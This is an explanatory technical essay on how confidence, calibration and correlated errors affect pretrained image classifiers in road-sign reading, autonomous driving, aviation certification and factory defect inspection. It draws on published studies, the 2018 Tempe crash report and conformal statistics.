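In Carter and colleagues' pixel search, a few pixels of sky were enough for Inception v3 to keep its label with at least 90% confidence on two ImageNet photographs, one of a traffic light and one of a street sign. They therefore advise checking carefully for this fault in autonomous vehicles that depend on such models. Sky may predict traffic lights because people usually photograph them from below. Similarly, the pixels that were enough for a photograph of a giant panda included bamboo, which probably appears in many panda photographs.

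These examples are weak evidence about cars. Inception v3 is an older network, the photographs come from the web, and the network may not rely on a sufficient set when it has the whole picture. ImageNet's label "traffic light" also doesn't distinguish red from green, as a car must, and the sky provides little information about the light's colour.

A sign's surroundings can still affect how a classifier in a car labels it. In Mishra and colleagues' system, a detector draws a box around each sign, and the classifier sees that box plus a margin of 20% of its width or height on each side. The enlarged picture has 1.96 times the area of the box (1.4 × 1.4), so almost half of it shows surroundings. They added the margin because the background and the mounting can help to identify a sign. But if most school-zone signs in the training pictures hang on yellow poles, the classifier can learn to use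 the pole as a shortcut. The removal test is easy to apply here by masking the margin and checking whether the label stays the same, then repeating the check with the sign masked instead.

### Errors that repeat from frame to frame

A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 1,800 frames a minute. If a classifier is wrong on one frame in 1,000 and its errors are independent, it makes about 1.8 errors a minute. A majority vote over each group of five frames removes nearly all of these errors, because the vote is wrong only if at least three of the five frames are wrong. The probability of that is about 10 × 0.001³, or one in 100 million. At 360 votes a minute, that is about one wrong vote every 4,600 hours.

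Now suppose the classifier is right on every frame of 999 signs and wrong on every frame of one other sign, because it relies on a misleading shortcut there. If all the signs are in view for equally long, the error rate is again one frame in 1,000, but voting across frames removes none of the errors. A confidence of 99.9% on every frame would be perfectly calibrated in both cases, so checking calibration frame by frame wouldn't reveal the difference.

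Real errors lie between these extremes. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested a network on series of photographs taken as a car approached German traffic signs. They added nine kinds of simulated image defects, such as rain, darkness and dirt on the lens, in combinations based on weather records and street locations. The network was wrong on 7.89% of single frames, while a majority vote across frames was wrong on 3.69% of the series by the tenth frame.

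If the errors had been independent, the vote after ten frames would have been wrong at most 0.06% of the time, even counting every tie as an error. The measured rate was more than 60 times as high. Dirt on a lens stays there for the whole approach and keeps affecting the classifier. The exact figure depends partly on the experiment's design, which gave each series one weather setting, but weather rarely changes in the few seconds a car takes to pass a sign.

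A claim of 99.9% accuracy requires about 3,000 independent test cases without an error. A camera records that many frames in 100 seconds, but they may show only a few dozen signs, and frames of the same sign are not independent. Testers should therefore count signs or runway approaches instead of frames, and calculate calibration for the final answer on each one.

### Estimating errors from rain, dirt and darkness

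Groß and colleagues built an uncertainty wrapper, a separate model that estimates how likely the classifier is to be wrong in the current conditions. It treats the classifier as a closed box and doesn't need its softmax confidence. The wrapper works as follows:

1. A decision tree sorts images by conditions such as rain, haze or a steamed-up lens, so that each group has a similar error rate.
2. On separate calibration images, the wrapper measures each group's error rate and adds a margin for chance, at a confidence level of 99.9%.
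3. In use, it assigns each new image to a group and reports that group's error limit.

A wrapper can also check whether the classifier is being used where it should be. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* gives the example of comparing a vehicle's GPS position with the region the developers designed the sign reader for. Groß and colleagues left this check out because all their images came from the intended region.

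For a series of frames, the wrapper also uses the number of frames so far, how many agree with the current vote, how many different labels have appeared and how certain the predictions for the agreeing frames were. Groß and colleagues compared this with three simpler ways of combining the error estimates. The second column shows each simple rule's result for three frames with estimated errors of 8%, 5% and 2%. The last column shows how much overconfidence adds to the Brier score.

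| Method | Combined error for 8%, 5%, 2% | Brier score | Part due to overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the estimates | 0.008% | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Take the lowest | 2% | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Take the highest | 8% | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Wrapper for series | – | 0.0356 | 0.0 |

Multiplying the uncertainty estimates from individual frames assumes that their errors are independent, and it made the combined estimates highly overconfident. Taking the highest estimate avoided this but overstated the uncertainty so much that it lost much of the benefit of having several frames. The wrapper for series of frames had the best Brier score and no measurable overconfidence. In 65.9% of cases, it could limit the chance of an error to 0.72%, or about seven wrong answers in 1,000.

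That limit may be too optimistic. The calibration images came from 392 sign approaches, each repeated under 28 artificial settings, so many of them show the same sign. If the calculation treats them as independent, its margin for chance is too small. A car on the road must also detect rain or a dirty lens before the wrapper can allow for it.

A wrapper is also poor at detecting shortcuts. If a yellow pole misleads the classifier on a clear day, the conditions look good and the classifier gives the same answer in every frame, so the estimated error will be low. Groß and colleagues tested the method on a convolutional network trained on traffic signs. The wrapper could be fitted to a large pretrained classifier, but its error limits would have to be measured again.

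### A sign reader that locks its answer

Mishra and colleagues ran a newer test that includes a pretrained vision-language model, CLIP. They tested sign readers on a collection of night-time sign photographs from India and on the videos from which the photographs had been selected. The cameras and routes were the same, but the videos also contained the badly blurred or glaring frames that the collection's creators had discarded. The accuracy of LENS-Net, which uses CLIP, fell 19.8 percentage points, from 88.4% on the photographs to 68.6% on the videos. Two sign readers that don't use CLIP lost 16.8 and 20.9 points, so CLIP's pretraining gave no clear protection.

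These figures include signs a detector missed or located badly, so they don't isolate classification errors. They also don't show whether the models were overconfident, because none of the metrics compares confidence with accuracy.

Mishra and colleagues' system uses a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which is far smaller than CLIP's training set. The system keeps the last five classifications of each sign for voting, and locks a label once it has appeared at least three times with a high enough average confidence. Together, voting and locking raised accuracy from 64.8% to 75.3%, but either one alone made little difference or lowered accuracy. Adding the whole procedure to another sign reader lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 67.0%, partly because the procedure's filters discarded or relabelled some detections.

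Consistent labels aren't necessarily correct, since a system that gives the same wrong label throughout an approach scores 100% for consistency. Locking without counting votes kept the same label across 98.8% of consecutive frame pairs, compared with 97.8% for voting without locking, but was less accurate (62.6% against 65.2%).

Overconfidence can make a wrong label hard to replace once it is locked. A new label must appear often enough and have an average confidence that exceeds the locked label's by a set margin. If the wrong label's average confidence is 95% and the margin is 10 points, the new label would need more than 105%, which is impossible. The rule can work as intended only if the classifier's wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than its right ones.

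Mishra and colleagues tested a classifier on a video with road signs in unusual forms and signs of types missing from the 41 training classes. Accuracy was 37.1%, and they report that the main failure was misclassifying unknown signs with high confidence. They propose adding a detector for unfamiliar inputs so that the system can abstain.

### Other sensors and maps

A car can check one sensor against another. Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can detect an obstacle that the camera has misread. If a camera misses one obstacle in 1,000, lidar misses one in 100, and their errors are independent, the two would miss the same obstacle once in 100,000.

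Fog can make a camera and lidar fail together. Suppose 1% of obstacles appear in fog, where the camera misses 5% of them and lidar misses 20%. Even if the errors are otherwise independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle 1% of the time in fog, which amounts to one in 10,000 of all obstacles. That is ten times the first estimate of one in 100,000, although neither sensor's overall error rate has to change. Testers therefore need to measure how often the sensors fail at the same time in the worst conditions the car will encounter.

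For some tasks, there is little to compare with the camera's output. Lidar can locate a traffic light but can't detect whether it is red. A map can show where the light stands and which speed limit normally applies, but not the light's current colour or a temporary limit at roadworks. The test car in the next example could drive itself only on routes that its developer had already mapped, including their signs and signals. Its forward camera read signs and lights. Lidar helped to detect obstacles, make the map and confirm the car's position, so a lidar fault could have affected all three.

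### The 2018 crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The accident report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, shows how the car's software kept changing its label for her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
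| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not use them to work out that she was crossing the road. The car was still about 50 metres away when the software first labelled her a bicycle. Braking within the software's limits would have stopped the car in roughly 42 metres, so a correct prediction at that moment could have prevented the collision.

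Locking the label might not have helped, because if the software had locked "vehicle", it could have kept predicting that the pedestrian would travel along the next lane. A better remedy was to keep her past positions regardless of the label, and Uber made this change after the crash.

Several protections also depended on one another. Volvo's factory-fitted collision avoidance was off, as designed, during tests of Uber's system. When Uber's software recognised the emergency, it delayed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms and relied on the operator to step in, but it did not alert her at the start of that second. She had been looking down, and her phone was streaming a television programme. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test cars.

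The crash is evidence about unstable classification, not about large pretrained image classifiers. The car had cameras, but the NTSB's timeline attributes these labels to radar and lidar. The timeline also gives no confidence figures, so it can't show that misplaced confidence caused the crash. Investigators could tell whether misplaced confidence has caused other accidents only if vehicles stored the classifier's confidence along with its labels.

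### Standards and proposed aviation rules

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. An overconfident classifier can cause such hazards even when no part is broken. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. A buyer can ask how a supplier's safety case under these standards addresses calibration, unfamiliar signs and errors that persist throughout a vehicle's approach to a sign.

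The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the proposal as the first of two stages, intended to prepare for AI that assists people or works with them as a team. In a separate draft of its guidance, EASA explores a level of AI beyond assistance and cooperation.

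The safety assessment chapter of *CoDANN II*, a report by EASA and the company Daedalean, covers uncertainty estimation, inputs unlike the training data, and the combination of neural networks with conventional tracking. In a 2026 conference paper, EASA says that users need enough information to understand a system's limitations, assumptions and outputs, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not sufficient. The Tempe crash, for example, happened with an operator in the car.

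The first approvals of AI systems in aircraft may provide little evidence about image classifiers. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expects that the first applications might be warnings of runway overruns, followed by traffic detection. An overrun warning can work from speed and position without a camera. Traffic detection would be a closer test of image classifiers if it used a camera.

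EASA's proposal responds to the section of the EU's AI Act that contains Article 15, the accuracy requirement discussed for medical devices. Unless EASA's final specifications require more, a manufacturer could report accuracy on single frames without reporting how often its system misreads a whole landing approach.

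## Factory inspection

A factory can inspect parts with a pretrained model in two ways. It can fine-tune a classifier on photographs of sound parts and of each known defect, such as cracks and pores. Or it can use an anomaly detector, which measures how much a new part differs from good ones and needs no examples of defective parts. Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Benchmarks to Reality* that detectors are appealing because nobody can list every possible defect before production starts. A classifier has no label for a new kind of defect, so it may classify the part as sound. A detector may flag the defect, but it may also flag a harmless oil stain.

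### From an anomaly score to a probability

PatchCore, a widely used detector, works as follows:

1. A pretrained network converts every small patch of the good photographs into a list of numbers and stores it.
2. For a new part, the detector measures the distance from each patch to the most similar stored patch.
3. The largest of these distances is the part's anomaly score.

A score of 14 has no unit and means nothing until someone compares it with the scores of other parts. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes how to do this with good parts that played no role in training. The new part's rank among them gives a p-value:

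p = (1 + number of good parts that score at least as high) / (number of good parts + 1)

If a new part scores 14, and 9 of 999 good parts score 14 or more, the new part's p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%. This calculation is valid for any detector, provided the new good parts come from the same source as the old ones.

A part with a p-value of 1% can have much less than a 99% chance of being defective. Suppose one part in 1,000 is defective, and flagging every part with a p-value of 1% or less catches 95% of the defects. Of 100,000 parts, the factory would flag 95 defective ones and about 999 good ones, so a flagged part would have only about a 9% chance of being defective. Calculating that chance requires data on defective parts as well as good ones.

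### Five missed defects in 100,000 parts

Suppose a factory line makes 100,000 parts, of which 100 are defective. A classifier rejects 95 of the defective parts but passes the other five, along with all 99,900 sound parts. It assigns over 99% confidence to each part it passes. Its accuracy is 99.995%, even though one in 20 defective parts reaches the customer. Catching the last five would raise accuracy by only 0.005 percentage points.

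Average calibration does not reveal missed defects either. If the classifier's mean confidence in its passes is 99.9% and 99.995% of them are correct, it is slightly underconfident. It would still be underconfident if it passed 50 of the 100 defective parts, because 99.95% of its passes would be correct.

The factory should measure the escape rate instead:

escape rate = defective parts passed with high confidence / all defective parts

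In this example, the escape rate, or the share of defective items that pass inspection, is 5%. The share of passed items that are defective is about 50 in a million. A batch with ten times as many defects would raise that share about tenfold, but the escape rate would stay the same as long as the defects looked the same.

Measuring the escape rate requires defective parts, and checking randomly chosen passed parts is a slow way to find them. A check of 1,000 passed parts would have only a 5% chance of including any of the five escapes. Parts that the classifier rejected can't be used instead, because by definition they include no escapes. Customer returns and periods when people inspect every part are better sources.

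Escapes follow the same rule as the roughly 3,000 error-free cases needed earlier to claim 99.9% accuracy. If none escapes, the number of independent defective parts needed to rule out an escape rate of r with 95% assurance is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

| Escape rate to rule out | Defective parts needed if none escapes | If one escapes | Production needed to supply the first number, at one defect in 1,000 |
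|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 59,000 parts |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 299,000 parts |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 3 million parts |

In the example, five of the 100 defective parts escaped, which is compatible with an escape rate from about 2% to 11%. The numbers in the table apply to each type of defect separately, because testing a classifier on 299 cracks provides no evidence of how well it detects pores.

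### A limit on false alarms doesn't limit escapes

In *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, Deng (2026) applies the same formula to good parts. If a factory sets its threshold at the highest score among 299 good parts, it can claim with 95% assurance that at most 1% of future good parts will set off an alarm. With 150 good parts, the lowest limit it can claim is about 2%.

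Deng tested such thresholds with a target of at most 10% false alarms. On one type of image, a detector based on DINOv2 had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.974 but missed 29% of the small defects on average. Across three random choices of good parts, it found between 45.5% and 87.9% of these defects, while its AUC hardly changed. On photographs of magnetic tiles, two detectors kept average false alarms below 8% but missed more than 60% of the defects.

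A factory needs to test the threshold on defective parts as well as good ones. Deng considers a 10% false alarm rate suitable for a first screening followed by human review, but a reviewer who sees only the alarms will miss any defect that didn't trigger one.

### When better image resizing hides defects

Kauffmann and colleagues, whose X-ray study found a model that relied on printed text, also examined anomaly detectors. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the work, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary by the researchers' institute, BIFOLD.

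The researchers built a simple detector, D2Neighbors, that compares a part's pixels directly with those of good parts. It did well on five kinds of product (bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood) from MVTec AD, a standard collection of inspection photographs. When they traced its scores back to the pixels, they found that the scores came mostly from the defects, but also noticeably from fine detail in the background.

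The researchers then changed only the software that shrinks the photographs. The original method kept some pixels and skipped the rest, while the new one smoothed the transitions between neighbouring pixels. This improved the images, but D2Neighbors then missed 26% of defects, up from 4%.

Suppose, for example, that fine detail adds 60 to every part's score and a scratch adds another 30. Good parts score 60 and scratched ones 90, so a threshold of 75 separates them. If smoother resizing halves fine detail's contribution, good parts score 30 and scratched ones 60, so every scratched part passes. A new threshold of 45 would separate them again.

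Kauffmann and colleagues removed the cause instead, by blurring each image slightly before the detector processed it. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of defects found:

| Detector | Original resizing | Smoother resizing | Original, with blur | Smoother, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

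PatchCore's result is more relevant to large pretrained models because D2Neighbors uses no pretrained network. PatchCore lost about half as much as D2Neighbors, so pretrained features gave some protection, but an invisible software update still harmed it. The blur is risky as a general remedy because it could also erase a hairline crack.

### Changed lighting on MVTec AD 2

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder collection when MVTec AD was close to solved. The new collection has more than 8,000 photographs for eight inspection tasks, and they show subjects such as transparent objects and extremely small defects. The training photographs show only parts without defects. According to MVTec, the company that publishes the collection, the test photographs include lighting that may not occur in training.

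Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues report a 2025 competition on this collection. The scores are F1 for individual pixels, so they measure how well each detector outlined the defects:

| Detector | Same lighting as in training | Mixed lighting | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSFlow (older) | 21.8% | 9.0% | 59% |
| EfficientAD (older) | 15.4% | 8.0% | 48% |
| PatchCore (older) | 3.7% | 3.4% | 8% |
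| SuperAD | 47.8% | 43.2% | 10% |
| RoBiS | 51.0% | 46.5% | 9% |
| ISVL (winner) | 53.8% | 51.4% | 4% |

SuperAD stores features of good images much as PatchCore does, but takes them from DINOv2. Heckler-Kram and colleagues say large pretrained networks were pivotal to the improvement. The entries also used large images and new ways to clean up the outlines, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. The mixed set contains some photographs in the original lighting, so the loss is probably larger under new lighting alone.

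A poor outline matters less if the factory only needs to accept or reject the whole part. *RoBiS* (2025) reports a whole-image F1 of 79.6% in the original lighting and 79.9% in the mixed lighting, so lighting had almost no effect on that decision. But an F1 of 80% is low for a factory, because if false alarms and misses are equally common, about one defective part in five passes inspection.

*Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compares two versions of another detector under each kind of lighting. Under one lighting change, the AUC for whole images fell by 5.1 points for the first version and 1.7 for the second. For locating defects, the second version lost more, 9.3 points against 4.3. A factory should therefore choose a detector by the measure that matches the decision it has to make.

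Training under varied conditions may not be enough either. In *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025), the best detector had an AUC of only 81.3%, although its training images covered every lighting and camera setting in the test.

### When darker images raise false alarms

Resizing lowered the scores in Kauffmann and colleagues' test, but altering an image can also raise them. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, tested detectors of missing, extra or wrongly combined parts on a mix of unaltered images and images they had darkened or shrunk. The AUC of one leading detector fell from 97.7% to 68.1%, and that of another fell from 96.4% to 62.3%. Many altered images of good products scored higher than the median unaltered image of a defective product.

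Setting a separate threshold for each lighting level could recover some of this loss. Efe and Temizel calculated one AUC over all the conditions together. If darkening raised every score by the same amount, that AUC would fall even if defective products still ranked above good ones within each condition. Separate thresholds would correct for this shift, but not for any confusion between good and defective products in the same light.

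Efe and Temizel's alternative is a large pretrained classifier, a ConvNeXt that starts from DINOv3's parameters. They fine-tuned it on good images and on copies that an image generator had edited to contain a fault, such as two pins in a compartment meant for one. Its AUC was 93.2% on unaltered images and 92.5% on the mixed set, although its training images were not darkened or shrunk. The darkening and shrinking were simulated, and they make no claim about real changes of either kind.

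This classifier's anomaly score is 1 minus the total softmax probability of the "good" classes. Because up to half of the training images are defective, the score can overstate the probability of a defect on a line with few defects. If the score were calibrated for an even mix of good and defective parts, a score of 99% would correspond to about a 9% chance of a defect on a line where one part in 1,000 is defective, by the odds rule used earlier for screening patients.

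*Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) states that deep-learning inspection can be overconfident and uses conformal methods to outline defects. A change in lighting can invalidate the statistical guarantees of these methods, as it can for conformal methods that produce lists of labels.

### When a small pixel set is correct

A scratch may fill 1% of a photograph, so a classifier that needs only those pixels to label the image "scratched" is working as intended. If it needs half the image, it may be relying on something other than the scratch. Kelly and colleagues worried about classifiers that need only small sets of pixels, but for a defect of this kind, trust should depend on whether the pixels lie on the scratch, not on how few there are.

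The share of the set that lies on the scratch is more informative than whether the two overlap, which is not enough to show this because even a random set would overlap the scratch. The scratch covers about 500 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. A random 5% of the image, or about 2,500 pixels, would include about 25 of them, which is 1% of the set. The share can't exceed about 20% for a 5% set, even if the set covers the whole scratch.

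If a defect always occurs in the same place, a detector can hit it without responding to it. Deng tested whether this was happening by comparing each detector's highest-scoring locations with the outline of the defect in that image, and then with outlines from other images. On one type of image, the DINOv2 detector raised an alarm and hit the right outline in 68.7% of cases, but it would have hit an outline from another image in 68.0%. On another type, the figures were 38.2% and 12.3%, which is evidence that its response depended on where the defect was. A factory can run the same comparison on sufficient pixel sets.

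The argument for small sets doesn't extend to the answer "sound", because a scratch can be anywhere and a classifier can't rule one out from 5% of a part's surface. However, a small set for "sound" doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the rest of the image, since it may give a blank image the same label. A better test is to add realistic scratches at many positions on images of sound parts and record the blind spots, which are the positions where the answer stays "sound".

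### Checks when a camera, light or supplier changes

Deng recommends considering recalibration after any change to the detector, camera, lighting, tooling, material or process. Kauffmann and colleagues' result adds image software to that list. Lights also age, so some checks have to continue even when nobody has changed anything. After a change, people should inspect every part until the new set-up passes its checks.

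1. **Photograph the same parts twice.** Keep a store of good and defective parts, and photograph them with the old and new set-ups. Compare the two scores for each part, since an average can hide a few large drops. A new supplier's parts have no earlier photographs, so collect good and defective examples from that supplier.
2. **Reset the false alarm threshold.** Use good parts from the new conditions, at least 299 for a 1% limit. Parts from one batch may resemble each other, so spread the sample over several batches.
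3. **Measure escapes again at the new threshold.** Use 59 defective parts of each important type to rule out an escape rate of 5%, or 299 to rule out 1%. Include the defects that earlier escaped.
4. **Go beyond the new setting.** Baitieva (2025), in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, simulated drift by applying one or two changes to each test image, including blur, noise, shadows, camera movement and brightness from half to one and a half times the original. If a small change already causes escapes, the set-up has no margin for ageing lights.
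5. **Check the location of alarms.** Compare them with the outlines of the defects and with outlines from other images. If a new clamp or reflection attracts them, correct that before adjusting the threshold.
6. **Plot p-values over time.** *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes a control chart for this. Among 200 good parts, about ten should have a p-value below 5%. Twenty or more suggests that scores have risen and false alarms will follow. Two or fewer suggests that scores have fallen, as they did after the change in resizing, and an operator who watches only for extra alarms would mistake this for an unusually good day.
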